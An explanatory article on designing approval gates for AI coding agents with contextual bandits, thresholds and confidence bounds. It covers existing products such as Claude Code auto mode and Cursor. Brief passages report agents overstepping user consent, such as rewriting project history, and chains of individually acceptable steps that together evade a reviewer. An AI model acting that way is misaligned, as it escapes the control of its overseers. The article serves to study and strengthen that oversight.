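# Contextual bandits for learning which agent actions to approve automatically

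## What are an approval gate and a contextual bandit?

An AI agent is a language model that can use tools, for example to run commands on a computer, edit files, send messages or change database records. An approval gate checks each action the agent proposes before it runs and decides whether to allow it, block it or ask a person. A contextual bandit is a method for learning from repeated decisions. Each time, it observes the circumstances, makes one choice and sees the result of that choice, but not what the alternatives would have led to. A gate built on a contextual bandit asks a person about many actions at first and uses the answers to learn which actions to allow without review.

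### From tool call to execution

Suppose a small company runs an online shop and has given a coding agent a test workspace with a copy of the shop's code and a test database of made-up orders. The agent does most of its work there, but occasionally a task takes it into production, the live system with real customers' orders. One person, the reviewer, answers all of the gate's approval requests.

Suppose a person asks an agent to add a delivery date to a database's table of orders. The language model cannot access the database directly. It produces text, including tool calls, which are structured requests that name a tool and its arguments. In this example, the call names the shell tool and gives a command that applies a migration (a script that changes a database's structure). A host program receives the call, and the gate inside that program handles it before it reaches the machine. The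 gate's input, called the context, consists of the tool, the arguments, the target database, and the task that the person set.

If the gate allows the command, the host program runs it and passes the result back to the model, which then proposes its next action. If the gate blocks it, the model gets a refusal instead. If the gate asks for a review, the agent waits until the reviewer approves or rejects the command. The reviewer's decision is the review label, 1 for approve and 0 for reject. Only actions sent to the reviewer have this label.

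Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, has a gate of this sort with several checks in a fixed order, and the first one that applies decides. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, rules written by the user or the organization come first. Next, Claude Code allows read-only actions and edits to files in the working directory, except for a few protected paths. In "auto mode", a second language model reviews any other action and decides whether to allow it in the person's place. In the shop, the edit that writes the migration script would pass at the second check. The commands that apply the script to the test database and to production would both go to the second model, which blocks production migrations by default. After a block, the agent looks for another way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking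 the person.

### Rules, saved grants and classifiers

The simplest gate is a list of rules. Anthropic's *Configure permissions* explains that Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, so a deny rule overrides an allow rule when both match. Such rules are predictable and take little computation. But they match a command's text, which is a poor guide to what the command does. Anthropic warns that a rule meant to restrict the download tool `curl` to GitHub addresses fails to match if an option comes before the address, and that a rule allowing anything after `devbox run` also allows `devbox run rm -rf .`, which deletes the current folder. The shop could easily have a worse problem if its migration command reads its target from a settings file. The command would then be identical for the test and production databases, and no rule that matches text could distinguish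 them.

People also create rules when they choose "Yes, don't ask again" at a prompt. In Claude Code, this approval lasts until the end of the session for file edits, but is permanent within the project folder for a shell command. In the command-line version of GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, permanently approving one web address covers its whole domain in all of the user's sessions, though deny rules still take precedence. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, surveyed 21 agent products, 15 of which asked for approval at runtime. They object that "always allow" clicks only widen the trusted set, and that no product had a principled way to shrink it.

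Users can delete a rule by hand, but the usage figures do not suggest that they do so often. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 49.5% of active command-line users had written an allow rule for shell commands in June 2026, a share that was rising by about five percentage points every five weeks. About 5% allowed any shell command. Another 43% allowed an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as broad, because a Python script can do whatever a shell command can. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizable minority of OpenAI's internal users also let every command beginning with "python" run outside the sandbox (a walled-off environment with limited access to files and the network). Auto mode suspends the broadest allow rules while it is on and restores them when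 the user leaves it.

Auto mode takes a newer approach, in which a classifier (a model that sorts actions into acceptable and unacceptable) takes over most of the reviewing. Anthropic launched it on March 24, 2026 (Willison, 2026, *Auto mode for Claude Code*). At launch, it was available to Team subscribers whose administrator had agreed, and manual approval remained the default, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call*.

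Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a two-stage classifier. The first stage gives a quick yes or no and errs toward blocking, and the slower second stage reasons about whatever the first flagged. Both receive the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade the classifier to allow an action. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees, the two stages together blocked 0.4% of harmless actions. On 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped, they allowed 17%, a rough estimate because it represents only about nine actions. A learning gate would count these as false allows, which are actions run without review that the reviewer would have rejected. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had consented to the action. For instance,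 a user had said "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the classifier treated that as permission to overwrite the project's history.

These products have changed quickly since the spring. On August 14, 2026, auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. On October 22, Anthropic announced the same default for most of its Claude apps, while advising people to review high-stakes changes to production themselves. Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, made a similar scheme its recommended default on May 29. Known-safe calls run immediately, other shell commands run in a sandbox where possible, and a classifier reviews the rest. Cursor's *Run Modes* also records that the company had retired its "Ask Every Time" setting a week earlier. Copilot in the VS Code editor offers ordinary approvals, a level that bypasses them, and Autopilot, in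 which agents "approve their own actions" (GitHub, 2026). Wang and colleagues found no product that used a model to check actions against the user's intent as of April 2026. Auto mode had already been available for some weeks by then, so that finding was out of date almost as soon as it appeared.

These gates do not really learn from the reviewer. Anthropic ships its classifier's instructions as a fixed template with slots where a customer can describe trusted systems, things to block and exceptions. Cursor takes plain-English instructions for the same purpose. To correct a gate, somebody has to notice that it is wrong and write an instruction. The gates do not use the hundreds of yes and no answers that a reviewer has already given, except where a click saved a rule.

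### Why learn from the answers

A person may have to answer many of these requests, even in a short session. In two short tests of Copilot's default setting, Visual Studio Magazine (2026) had to approve actions nine times in one and thirteen times in the other. In OpenAI's illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions by its coding agent Codex, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox, and the other 720 would each have had to wait for a person under manual approval. Trębacz and colleagues report that when a model reviewed those 720 instead, it refused seven, and three ended in a question to the user.

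Users approve nearly all the actions that agents ask about. The often-used figure of 93% comes from Anthropic's engineering account of auto mode, which gives no sample size, period or breakdown by kind of action for this share of manual prompts accepted. By August 2026 Anthropic put the figure for Claude Code at 97%. It is not clear whether behavior changed or the two counts cover different users and prompts, so together they show only that the approval rate is above 90%. Both figures measure how often users click "approve", not how often the actions are safe. Anthropic interprets the higher one as a sign that many users approve by reflex, although the same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude proposed.

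An overall approval rate also hides differences that matter to a gate. Suppose the shop has 100 prompts, with invented numbers. Ninety concern the test workspace, and the reviewer approves 89 of them. Ten concern production, and the reviewer approves four. The overall approval rate is 93%. A gate that used only this rate could run everything, making seven false allows, six of them in production, or it could keep asking about all 100. A gate that used the target as part of the context could run the 90 test actions and ask about the ten production actions. It would make one false allow and cut interruptions by 90%. Whether that false allow is tolerable depends on how bad it is compared with an interruption.

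*Confirmation Fatigue and the Protocol Gap in Agentic AI Oversight* (Ou, 2026) proposes a contextual bandit that would learn which calls a user always approves and move those to automatic approval, while keeping up the scrutiny of new kinds of action and kinds the user has rejected before. The paper reports no test of this idea. The two rates are hard to learn because the gate gets information about production actions only when it asks the user about them.

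### The bandit problem

The name "bandit" comes from "one-armed bandit", an old term for a slot machine. A gambler faces a row of machines that pay out at different, unknown rates and must choose which to play. Each pull gives the gambler a payoff and some information about that machine, but the gambler never learns what the other machines would have paid on that turn. The mathematician Herbert Robbins gave the problem its modern form in 1952.

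In the contextual version, the gambler gets a clue before each pull. For example, there might be a lamp above two machines. The left machine pays out one unit with probability 0.6 when the lamp is green and 0.3 when it is red. The right machine pays out one unit with probability 0.4 whatever the color. The lamp's color is the context, and a rule that turns contexts into choices is a policy. The best policy here is to play left on green and right on red. Over 1,000 rounds, half of them green, it earns 500 units on average, compared with 450 for always playing left and 400 for always playing right.

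Each round *t* of a contextual bandit therefore has the same steps. A context xₜ arrives. The learner makes a choice aₜ and receives a reward rₜ for that choice alone. It then updates its estimate of f(x, a), the expected reward of choice a in context x. Regret is the total reward lost compared with a policy that knew f from the start:

R(T) = Σₜ [ maxₐ f(xₜ, a) − f(xₜ, aₜ) ], summed over rounds t = 1 to T.

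The gambler who always plays left has a regret of 50 after 1,000 rounds and 100 after 2,000. This regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds because the gambler never improves. A good learner's regret also grows, but more and more slowly, so its average regret per round shrinks toward zero. Some analyses instead measure regret against the best policy in hindsight from a given set, which is useful when no policy in the set is perfect.

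To keep regret down, the learner has to explore, which means making some choices partly to gain information. Suppose the gambler tries each machine once under a green lamp, and the left one pays nothing while the right one pays. The probability of this is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%. A gambler who then always plays the machine with the better average will never try the left one under green again, because its average stays at zero and the right machine's average can never fall that low. The gambler loses an average of 0.2 units per green round forever. The crudest remedy is to pick a machine at random on a small fraction of rounds. Better methods explore the machines whose estimated payoffs are still uncertain.

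Supervised learning, the usual way to train a classifier, does not have this difficulty, because the learner gets a complete set of examples with correct answers, and its predictions don't affect which answers it sees. Training the shop's gate that way would require the reviewer to label every action, including those a finished gate would run or refuse without asking. In use, the gate gets labels only for the actions it asks about. It gets even less feedback than the gambler, who sees a payout from whichever machine he plays. When the gate allows a migration, the reviewer doesn't tell it whether that was right. If the gate starts blocking production migrations after two early rejections, it will collect no further evidence about them, like the gambler who gave up on the left machine.

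Full reinforcement learning is more general than a bandit, and harder, because the learner's choices change the situations it meets later and it has to credit or blame an early choice for results many steps on. A bandit assumes that a choice in one round doesn't affect later rounds, just as the lamp turns red or green regardless of which machine the gambler played. This simplification can cause problems for an approval gate. An approved migration changes the database on which the agent's next commands will act, and a blocked action prompts the agent to try a substitute. In OpenAI's snapshot, four of the seven refusals led Codex to continue by a safer path. A bandit gate would score the refusal and the substitute as two separate cases, and it could approve a series of steps that each look acceptable but together do something the reviewer would have stopped.

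## How does approving agent actions become a bandit problem?

The gambler in a bandit problem chooses among machines. These machines correspond to the gate's three possible responses to a command the agent has proposed: allow, ask and block. The command is part of the context because the agent chooses it before the gate acts. *Progressive Autonomy as Preference Learning* (Ou, 2026) also includes the state of the code and the session so far in the context. From the context, the gate estimates *p*, the approval probability.

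### What each choice costs and reveals

The gate gets a review label only when it asks for a review, but it may also learn from what happens after an action runs. After a production migration runs, with or without a review, the website may break within a minute, or a fault may appear three weeks later. If the gate blocks the migration, it gets neither a label nor an outcome.

Each choice also has a cost. Let *c* be the cost of one review, *L* the loss from a false allow, and *V* the loss from a wrongful block (refusing an action the reviewer would have approved).

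| Choice | Cost if the reviewer would approve | Cost if the reviewer would reject | Review label | Real outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 0 | L | None | Perhaps, later |
| Ask | c | c | Yes | Only after approval |
| Block | V | 0 | None | None |

Asking the reviewer has a known loss, and the answer reveals the loss for all three choices (allow, block or ask). When the gate allows or blocks an action without asking, the loss depends on an answer the reviewer never gave, so it stays hidden, whereas a gambler sees the payout from each machine he plays.

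### The two thresholds

Assume for now that the reviewer is always right and that the gate knows *p*. Allowing then costs (1 − p)L on average, asking costs c, and blocking costs pV. The gate should take the cheapest:

- Allowing is cheaper than asking when (1 − p)L < c, which means p > 1 − c/L.
- Blocking is cheaper than asking when pV < c, which means p < c/V.
- Asking is cheapest between the two thresholds.

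With c = 1, L = 10 and V = 5, the gate allows an action when p is above 0.9, blocks it when p is below 0.2, and asks in between. At p = 0.95, the expected loss is 0.5 for allowing, 1 for asking and 4.75 for blocking, so the gate should allow the action. At p = 0.6, the losses are 4, 1 and 3 in the same order, so it should ask. At p = 0.1, they are 9, 1 and 0.5, so it should block.

In the earlier example of the shop's 100 prompts, the reviewer approved 89 of 90 test actions and four of ten production actions, so the approval probabilities are about 0.99 and 0.4. Under the costs above, the gate allows the test actions and asks about the production actions. Its total cost is 20, with 10 from one false allow and 10 from ten reviews. Asking about everything would cost 100. A gate that used only the overall approval rate of 93% would allow everything, and its seven false allows would cost 70.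 Allowing the test actions remains the better choice until one false allow there costs more than 90 reviews.

The idea is much older than AI agents. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) described an optimum rule for when a pattern-recognition system should decline to classify something. *Granular Computing and Sequential Three-Way Decisions* (Yao, 2013) covers the general case of accepting, rejecting or deferring with two thresholds. *CATWAY* (Derner, 2026) applies Yao's theory to robots that follow spoken-style instructions. The general formula for the thresholds reduces to 1 − c/L and c/V when the penalty for asking a question is the same whatever the answer.

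The penalty for asking a question can vary, though. Derner gives the robot a penalty of 1 for a needless question about a clear instruction but 2 for a question about an unsafe one, because a person who insists may get the robot to carry it out. The penalty is 20 for executing an unsafe instruction and 4 for refusing a clear one. If the only doubt is whether an instruction is clear or unsafe, the robot should refuse when the probability that it is clear is below 0.4. If every question carried a penalty of 1, the robot should refuse only below 0.25.

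Each loss affects one threshold. If the shop raises L from 10 to 100, the upper threshold rises from 0.9 to 0.99 and the lower one stays at 0.2, so the gate asks more often but doesn't refuse more often. L can also depend on the context. If L is 200 for a false allow in production, the gate needs p > 0.995 to allow an action there, while 0.9 may still be enough in the test workspace.

Someone has to choose these numbers. Ou avoids deciding directly how bad each mistake is by tuning the two thresholds on simulated data, with a cap on the rate of false allows. But any upper threshold still implies how bad a false allow is relative to a review. An upper threshold of 0.99 implies that one false allow is as bad as 100 reviews.

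### When asking costs too much

As reviews become more expensive, the two thresholds move toward each other. They meet when c/V = 1 − c/L, or

c = VL/(V + L).

With L = 10 and V = 5, this is 50/15, or 3.33, and both thresholds are then 0.667. At that probability, allowing and blocking each cost 3.33 on average, and at any other probability one of them costs less. A review that costs more than 3.33 is therefore never the lowest-cost choice for the current action, so the gate should allow the action above 0.667 and block it below.

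*When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026) gives a similar cutoff for a robot that can either repair a fault based on its own diagnosis or ask a person first. When the penalty for asking is 1, the robot should ask if its diagnosis has less than a 0.82 chance of being right. This threshold falls to 0.59 at a penalty of 3 and 0.24 at a penalty of 6. At a penalty of 10, the robot should never ask.

*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) separates the cost of a review into the reviewer's effort and the time spent waiting. Suppose the effort of answering is worth 0.5 and each minute of waiting adds 0.1. A five-minute wait gives c = 1. If the reviewer goes to lunch for an hour, c rises to 6.5, and under the rule the gate stops asking and runs any action with more than a two-in-three chance of approval. Few teams would want that. With L raised to 100, the gate would run only actions with a chance of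 approval above 0.952 during lunch and block the rest. The choice of L matters much more when nobody is available to answer.

### Can a language model apply the rule itself?

The thresholds are useful only if the probabilities are calibrated, meaning the reviewer would approve about 90 of every 100 actions to which the gate gives a probability of 0.9. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) study a model that either acts on its own prediction or hands the decision to a person. They prove that 1 − c/L is the only threshold that minimizes expected cost when the probabilities are calibrated, and that a constant bias in either direction raises the cost.

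They also tested whether language models follow such a rule unaided. They gave eight models a stated accuracy for each prediction and recorded when they escalated. Some models were as likely to act as to escalate at about 54% accuracy, while others still preferred to escalate at 90%. Model size did not explain the difference. Telling one small model, Qwen3.5-9B, that an error was four times as bad as an escalation raised its share of correct choices only from 62.0% to 63.9%. Turning on its extended thinking mode as well raised the share to 78.8%.

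Derner's gate instead estimates the probabilities first and applies the costs in a separate calculation. In tests with three newer small models on household instructions, its average loss was 0.28 per instruction, compared with 0.57 to 0.83 for a plain prompt, a prompt that stated the costs, and an agent without a gate. This comparison overstates the benefit of the separate calculation, because Derner fitted the gate on 432 labeled instructions and the prompts had none. In two new robot settings, the gate had a significantly lower average loss in only nine of 18 comparisons. Still, keeping the costs out of the model lets a designer change them without retraining.

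### A review also teaches

The rule above accounts for how a reviewer's answer helps with the current action, but not with later ones. Suppose the agent starts using a new deployment tool, and the shop expects 100 such calls. For simplicity, assume the reviewer would either approve all of them or reject all of them, and the gate gives "approve all" a probability of 0.92. The rule allows the first call because 0.92 is above the 0.9 threshold. The gate gets no label, so its estimate stays at 0.92 and it allows the second call too. If no bad outcome comes to light, the expected loss over 100 calls is 100 × 0.08 × 10, or 80.

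Asking about the first call would cost 1 and show how to handle the other 99. Asking is worthwhile even if the tool comes up only twice, because two unreviewed calls have an expected cost of 1.6. It is also better than blocking every call. At p = 0.1, refusing all 100 calls costs 50 on average, while asking once would again cost 1 and show how to handle the rest.

Real approvals are rarely all or nothing, so the gate usually learns less from one answer than in this example. But the example shows why the gate needs exploration as well as thresholds. In Ou's simulation, a gate that asked only when *p* fell between its thresholds judged 76.5% of actions correctly, compared with 78.4% for a gate that asked the same number of questions at random. The difference is too small to show that random questions are better, but it doesn't support the idea that the gate also learns most by asking when *p*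 is between the thresholds.

### Apple tasting, label-efficient prediction and partial monitoring

Learning theorists have studied several problems with the same gaps in feedback. In apple tasting, a learner looks at each apple, decides whether to taste it, and finds out whether it is good only by tasting it. *Apple tasting and nearly one-sided learning* (Helmbold, Littlestone and Long, 1992) introduced the problem, and the journal version, *Apple Tasting*, followed in 2000. In *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (2026), the learner's record has a star in place of the label whenever the learner predicts 0, much as a gate's record has a blank after it blocks an action.

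A gate that could only allow an action or ask a reviewer would face the apple tasting problem, with asking equivalent to tasting. A gate that had no reviewer and could only allow or block would also face it, with running the action equivalent to tasting, provided that bad outcomes always came to light. Grant and Leslie (2021) list spam filtering and network traffic classification among the practical cases in *Apple Tasting Revisited*.

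Label-efficient prediction is closer to the full gate. *Efficient contextual partial monitoring with general function approximation* (Balagopalan, Qin and colleagues, 2026) describes a spam filter that can put an email in the inbox, put it in the spam folder, or ask the recipient at a fixed cost. Only asking reveals whether the email was spam. This is the gate's problem with L and V both equal to 1. The paper traces label-efficient prediction to 1997 work by Helmbold and others. Other versions limit the number of labels instead of assigning each a cost. *On Adaptivity in Information-constrained Online Learning* (2019) takes this approach, building on a 2005 paper by Cesa-Bianchi and others. For the shop, this could mean limiting the gate to 20 questions a day.

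Partial monitoring is the general theory that includes all of these. *Toward a Classification of Finite Partial-Monitoring Games* (2011) defines a game by two tables, which give the loss and the learner's observation for each combination of choice and hidden outcome. The table of the gate's losses and labels above contains both. In some games, the observations give too little information for any method to learn, a result that *An Adaptive Algorithm for Finite Stochastic Partial Monitoring* (2012) credits to Piccolboni and Schindelhauer in 2001. A gate that could only allow or block, and never saw an outcome, would face such a game.

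Strictly speaking, a gate that learns only from review labels has a partial-monitoring problem, not a bandit problem, but bandit methods can still work. Balagopalan and colleagues proved that a standard bandit exploration rule, which gives worse-looking choices lower probability, also works well for a class of partial-monitoring games that includes their spam filter, as long as the loss for asking a question is below 0.5. That limit is VL/(V + L) with V and L both equal to 1. Above it, asking never has the lowest expected loss for the current email, but it is still the only source of labels, so the learner has to ask some questions purely to learn, and its regret grows faster. Their analysis also assumes the same losses in every context, so it doesn't yet cover a gate with a higher L for production.

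### Agreement, outcomes or both

So far, the costs have depended on what the reviewer would have said, so a gate that learns from this reward is trained to agree with the reviewer. The reviewer's labels are quick and clear, and they match the gate's formal job of getting permission. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also treat the person's preference as the correct answer. In their lending data, the models predict whether the lender approved an application, not whether the borrower repaid.

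The other obvious reward is the action's real outcome, such as whether a migration damaged any orders. This is closer to what the shop cares about, but it is harder to learn from because damage may appear weeks later and may have several causes, and the gate gets no outcome for an action that never ran.

The two rewards can rank gates in opposite orders. In an invented example, an agent proposes 200 actions in a month. Ten of them run a cleanup script that deletes old backups, and the reviewer would approve all ten because the script looks like routine tidying. The reviewer would reject two of the other 190. A gate that allows everything agrees with the reviewer on 198 actions, or 99%, and its two false allows at L = 10 give it a penalty of 20. A gate that blocks the ten cleanups and allows the rest agrees on 188 actions, or 94%. It makes the same two false allows, and its ten wrongful blocks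 at V = 5 add 50, for a total penalty of 70.

Suppose one cleanup deleted the only good copy of last month's orders, and repairing the damage costs as much as 300 reviews. The two actions the reviewer would have rejected turned out to be harmless, and the extra storage for keeping the old backups costs as much as 10 reviews. Measured by outcomes, the gate with 99% agreement lost 300 and the gate with 94% agreement lost 10. Asking the reviewer about the cleanups wouldn't have helped, because the reviewer would have approved them.

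More labels don't solve this problem. *Provable Benefits of Policy Learning from Human Preferences in Contextual Bandit Problems* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2023) discusses a common model in which a person's rating is the true reward plus a bias and some random noise. With enough ratings the noise averages out, but the bias remains. If the bias is large enough to make a worse choice look better than the best one, a learner can't identify the best choice from the ratings.

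Outcomes alone would be a poor reward too. In the example, the two harmless false allows would count as successes, and the gate would learn to allow actions the reviewer would refuse whenever they cause no visible damage. A reviewer may have good reasons to refuse such an action, for example reading a customer's private messages.

A mixed reward combines the two. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) weighs the benefit to the task and long-term results that the user endorses against the harm from interruptions, questions, mistakes and lost privacy. The designer has to put all of these on one scale, and the gate's behavior depends on the weights. However large the benefit, the framework prohibits the agent from carrying out an external action if it doesn't know whether it has authorization, though it may still ask.

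## How does a linear bandit learn from approvals and rejections?

Both thresholds apply to the approval probability *p*, which the gate estimates from the reviewer's answers. The gate also needs a measure of how far off the estimate might be, because an estimate of 0.95 from 20 answers is less reliable than the same estimate from 2,000. A linear bandit calculates both numbers with formulas simple enough to check by hand. *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2010) introduced the best-known linear bandit, LinUCB, and used it to choose articles for Yahoo's front page. On a record of more than 33 million events, LinUCB got 12.5% more clicks than a standard bandit that ignored information about readers and articles.

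### From answers to an estimate

The gate first describes each action by a list of numbers, x, called its features. In the shop, one feature could be 1 for a production target and 0 for the test workspace, and another could be 1 for a command that deletes data. Most models also include a constant feature, which is 1 for every action. The model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. This sum, written xᵀθ, where θ is the list of weights, is the estimate of *p*. If the constant has a weight of 0.9 and production has a weight of −0.5, the estimate is 0.9 for a test action and 0.4 for a production action.

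To learn the weights, the gate keeps two running totals over the actions that the reviewer has answered:

V = λI + Σ xxᵀ

b = Σ xy

Here y is the review label (1 or 0), so b counts the approvals for each feature. V is a square table of numbers, unrelated to the loss V in the previous section. For yes-or-no features, Σxxᵀ counts how many labeled actions had each feature and how many had each pair of features. The term λI adds a constant, λ, to each single-feature count.

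Ridge regression estimates the weights as θ̂ = V⁻¹b, where multiplying by V⁻¹ is the matrix version of dividing by V. With only the constant feature, the estimate is the number of approvals divided by the sum of λ and the number of answers. The λ keeps the weights close to zero until there are enough answers to justify larger ones.

The confidence width for an action is

w(x) = β √(xᵀV⁻¹x).

The square root, or width factor, is large when the gate has few answers about actions with these features, and it shrinks as answers come in. β sets how cautious the gate is. If β is large enough and *p* is a weighted sum of the features (the realizability assumption), *p* probably lies within w(x) of the estimate. *Online Least Squares Estimation with Self-Normalized Processes* (2011) derives widths of this form by showing that the true weights probably lie in an ellipsoid around the estimated ones.

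Li and colleagues learned separate weights for each news article. Chu, Li and colleagues studied a version with one shared set in *Contextual Bandits with Linear Payoff Functions* (2011). A gate needs only one set because it predicts only the reviewer's answer.

*Online Semi-Supervised Learning with Bandit Feedback* (2020) points out that LinUCB needs a reward to update. When the gate allows or blocks an action automatically, LinUCB receives no reward, so both totals stay the same.

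### Lower bounds for allowing, upper bounds for blocking

The "UCB" in LinUCB stands for upper confidence bound, which is the estimate plus the width. In each round, LinUCB picks the article with the highest upper bound, an approach known as optimism. An unfamiliar article has a large width, which raises its upper bound, so LinUCB may show it even if its estimate is mediocre. If the reader ignores the article, the site loses one click and LinUCB gets evidence that the article is less popular than its upper bound suggested.

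A gate that followed the same rule would run unfamiliar actions because the reviewer might have approved them. A mistake could then lose the shop's orders instead of a click. A gate should explore by asking the reviewer, because running an action without asking provides no information about what the reviewer would approve.

The gate should therefore use the less favorable bound for each risky choice. With the thresholds of 0.9 and 0.2 from the previous section:

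- Allow the action if the lower bound is at least 0.9.
- Block it if the upper bound is at most 0.2.
- Otherwise, ask the reviewer.

Under this rule, the gate requests approval when its estimate falls between the thresholds or is too uncertain. Other query strategies also consider how much the bandit would learn from the answer.

### Twenty-four approvals

Suppose the shop's gate starts with only the constant feature, with λ = 1 and an illustrative β of 0.3. After *n* approvals in a row, the estimate is n/(n + 1) and the width is 0.3/√(n + 1).

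| Approvals in a row | Estimate | Width | Lower bound | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.30 | −0.30 | Ask |
| 5 | 0.833 | 0.122 | 0.711 | Ask |
| 10 | 0.909 | 0.090 | 0.819 | Ask |
| 23 | 0.958 | 0.061 | 0.897 | Ask |
| 24 | 0.960 | 0.060 | 0.900 | Allow |

At 24 approvals, the lower bound just reaches the threshold and the gate stops requesting review. Ridge regression starts every estimate at zero, so a new gate (first row) predicts a rejection. It requests review only because the upper bound of 0.3 is above the blocking threshold of 0.2. With β = 0.15, the gate would block the first action and, without a label to correct the estimate, every action after it.

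The number of approvals needed depends heavily on β. Li and colleagues give the formula β = 1 + √(ln(2/δ)/2) for a bound that fails with probability at most δ when the rewards are independent. For δ = 0.05, β is about 2.36, and the gate would need 575 approvals in a row before it allowed anything. That is very cautious for a single kind of action. A reviewer who approves such actions 90% of the time would approve 29 in a row less than 5% of the time, so 29 straight approvals are fair evidence of a rate above 90%.

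Li and colleagues warn that their formula may give too large a value for β, and they tuned β on a day of traffic with about 4.7 million events in which the site picked articles at random. A small shop has no such data, and if it chooses β by intuition, the stated error rate is no longer guaranteed.

### How a rejection affects other actions

Adding the production feature gives routine test actions the features (1, 0) and production actions (1, 1). After the 24 routine approvals, the agent proposes its first production migration. No production actions have been approved or rejected yet, so the weight of that feature is still zero and the estimate is 0.96, the same as for a routine action. But the width factor is 1.02, which makes the width 0.31, the lower bound 0.65 and the upper bound 1.27. The cautious rule uses the lower bound and asks for approval, whereas an optimistic gate would use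 the upper bound and run the migration.

Suppose the reviewer rejects this migration and the next one. The totals are now

V = [27 2; 2 3] and b = (24, 0),

with a semicolon between the rows of V. The 27 is the 26 answers plus λ, the 3 is the two production answers plus λ, and the 2s count the answers with both features. Solving for the weights gives 0.935 for the constant and −0.623 for production.

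The production estimate is 0.935 − 0.623, or 0.31. Its width factor is 0.58, so the bounds are 0.14 and 0.49, and the gate keeps sending production actions to the reviewer. The routine estimate has also fallen, from 0.96 to 0.935, and its lower bound is now about 0.88, so the gate starts sending routine actions to the reviewer again, although the reviewer has never rejected one. Nine more routine approvals bring the lower bound back to 0.9.

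This spillover happens because both kinds of action use the constant's weight. Fitting the two rejections perfectly would require a production weight of about −1. Ridge regression penalizes large weights, so it lowers the production weight part of the way and makes up some of the difference by lowering the constant's weight.

The shop could avoid spillover by replacing the constant with a "test" feature, so that each action has one feature. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) shows that LinUCB with one feature per choice reduces to an ordinary bandit without context. The routine lower bound would then stay at 0.90 whatever happened in production. But after only two rejections, the production estimate would be 0 with a width of 0.17. That puts the upper bound below 0.2, so the gate would start blocking production migrations, whereas with the shared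 constant it still asks about them.

Sharing also speeds up learning when the reviewer's answers are similar. If the reviewer had approved the production migrations instead, the gate with the shared constant would have started allowing them after nine approvals in a row, while a gate with separate features would have needed 24. Li and colleagues offer a compromise, a hybrid model in which all choices share some weights and each choice also has its own.

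### Logistic bandits for yes-or-no answers

A weighted sum can fall below 0 or rise above 1. If the model above had a third feature for deleting data, with a weight of −0.5, it would give a deletion in production an approval probability of −0.19. The block rule would still work, but a designer couldn't use the number to calculate expected costs because it wouldn't be a valid probability.

A logistic model keeps the weighted sum but treats it as a score, which an S-shaped curve converts into a probability:

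p = 1/(1 + e^(−xᵀθ)).

A score of 0 gives 0.5, a score of 2.2 gives 0.9 and a score of −1.39 gives 0.2. Faury, Abeille and colleagues (2020), in *Improved Optimistic Algorithms for Logistic Bandits*, fit the weights by maximizing the likelihood of the observed answers, minus a penalty of (λ/2)‖θ‖² for large weights. A matrix H takes the place of V:

H = λI + Σ p(1 − p) xxᵀ.

The factor p(1 − p) is the slope of the curve at that action's estimated probability of approval, p. It is 0.25 at p = 0.5 but about 0.01 at p = 0.99, so another approval of an action that the reviewer nearly always approves adds about 1/25 as much to H as an answer about an action with even odds of approval. This matters for approval gates because users approve more than 90% of requests.

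Faury and colleagues measure the difficulty with a constant, κ, the largest value of one divided by the curve's slope. In online advertising, where perhaps one view in a thousand leads to a click, κ is about 1,000, and the guarantees of earlier algorithms worsened in proportion to it. They show that most of this loss in the guarantees is avoidable, because where the curve is flat and the weights are hard to learn, errors in the weights make little difference to the probability.

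After the shop's 24 approvals, the logistic model with λ = 1 estimates a 0.906 probability of approval, compared with the linear model's 0.96. If the gate calculates a lower bound one standard deviation below the score and converts it to a probability, the bound is 0.84, so the gate still requests approval.

Spillover also remains in the logistic model. After the two production rejections, the routine estimate falls to 0.87 and the production estimate is still 0.64. The estimates are this close because a penalty of λ = 1 is much stricter on logistic weights than on linear ones, since logistic weights have to reach several units before a probability gets near 0 or 1. With λ = 0.1, the estimates are 0.97 and 0.23, so a designer should choose λ separately for each model.

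Logistic weights have no closed formula, so the simplest method refits the model after each answer. *Jointly Efficient and Optimal Algorithms for Logistic Bandits* (2022) replaces the refit with a small optimization that uses only the newest answer, then adds that answer's slope-weighted xxᵀ to the matrix. Either method is fast enough for a gate that gets a few dozen answers a day.

The size of the confidence width matters more, because if the bounds are wider than necessary, the user has to review more actions than necessary. *Improved Regret Bounds of (Multinomial) Logistic Bandits via Regret-to-Confidence-Set Conversion* (2023) obtained tighter bounds and lower regret in numerical tests, though *Learning What to Recommend* (2026) still bases its analysis on the bounds from Faury and colleagues.

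### Thompson sampling

Thompson sampling, which dates from 1933, replaces the confidence width with random draws. The learner keeps a posterior, a probability distribution over the possible weights given the answers so far. Each round, it draws one set of weights from the posterior and acts as if they were correct. When the weights are still uncertain, the draws vary widely, so the learner tries different choices.

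For a linear model, *Thompson Sampling for Contextual Bandits with Linear Payoffs* (Agrawal and Goyal, 2012) uses a bell-shaped posterior with mean θ̂ and covariance v²V⁻¹, where *v* sets the spread. θ̂ and V are the same as in LinUCB with λ = 1, so each answer updates the posterior through the same two totals. The paper's guarantees don't require the rewards to follow a bell curve, so the method also works with yes-or-no labels.

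Chapelle and Li had already tested the method on simulated and real data in *An Empirical Evaluation of Thompson Sampling* and found it highly competitive. According to Agrawal and Goyal, it also handled late or batched feedback better than other methods in those experiments. Feedback would arrive this way from a reviewer who lets requests queue up and answers them together.

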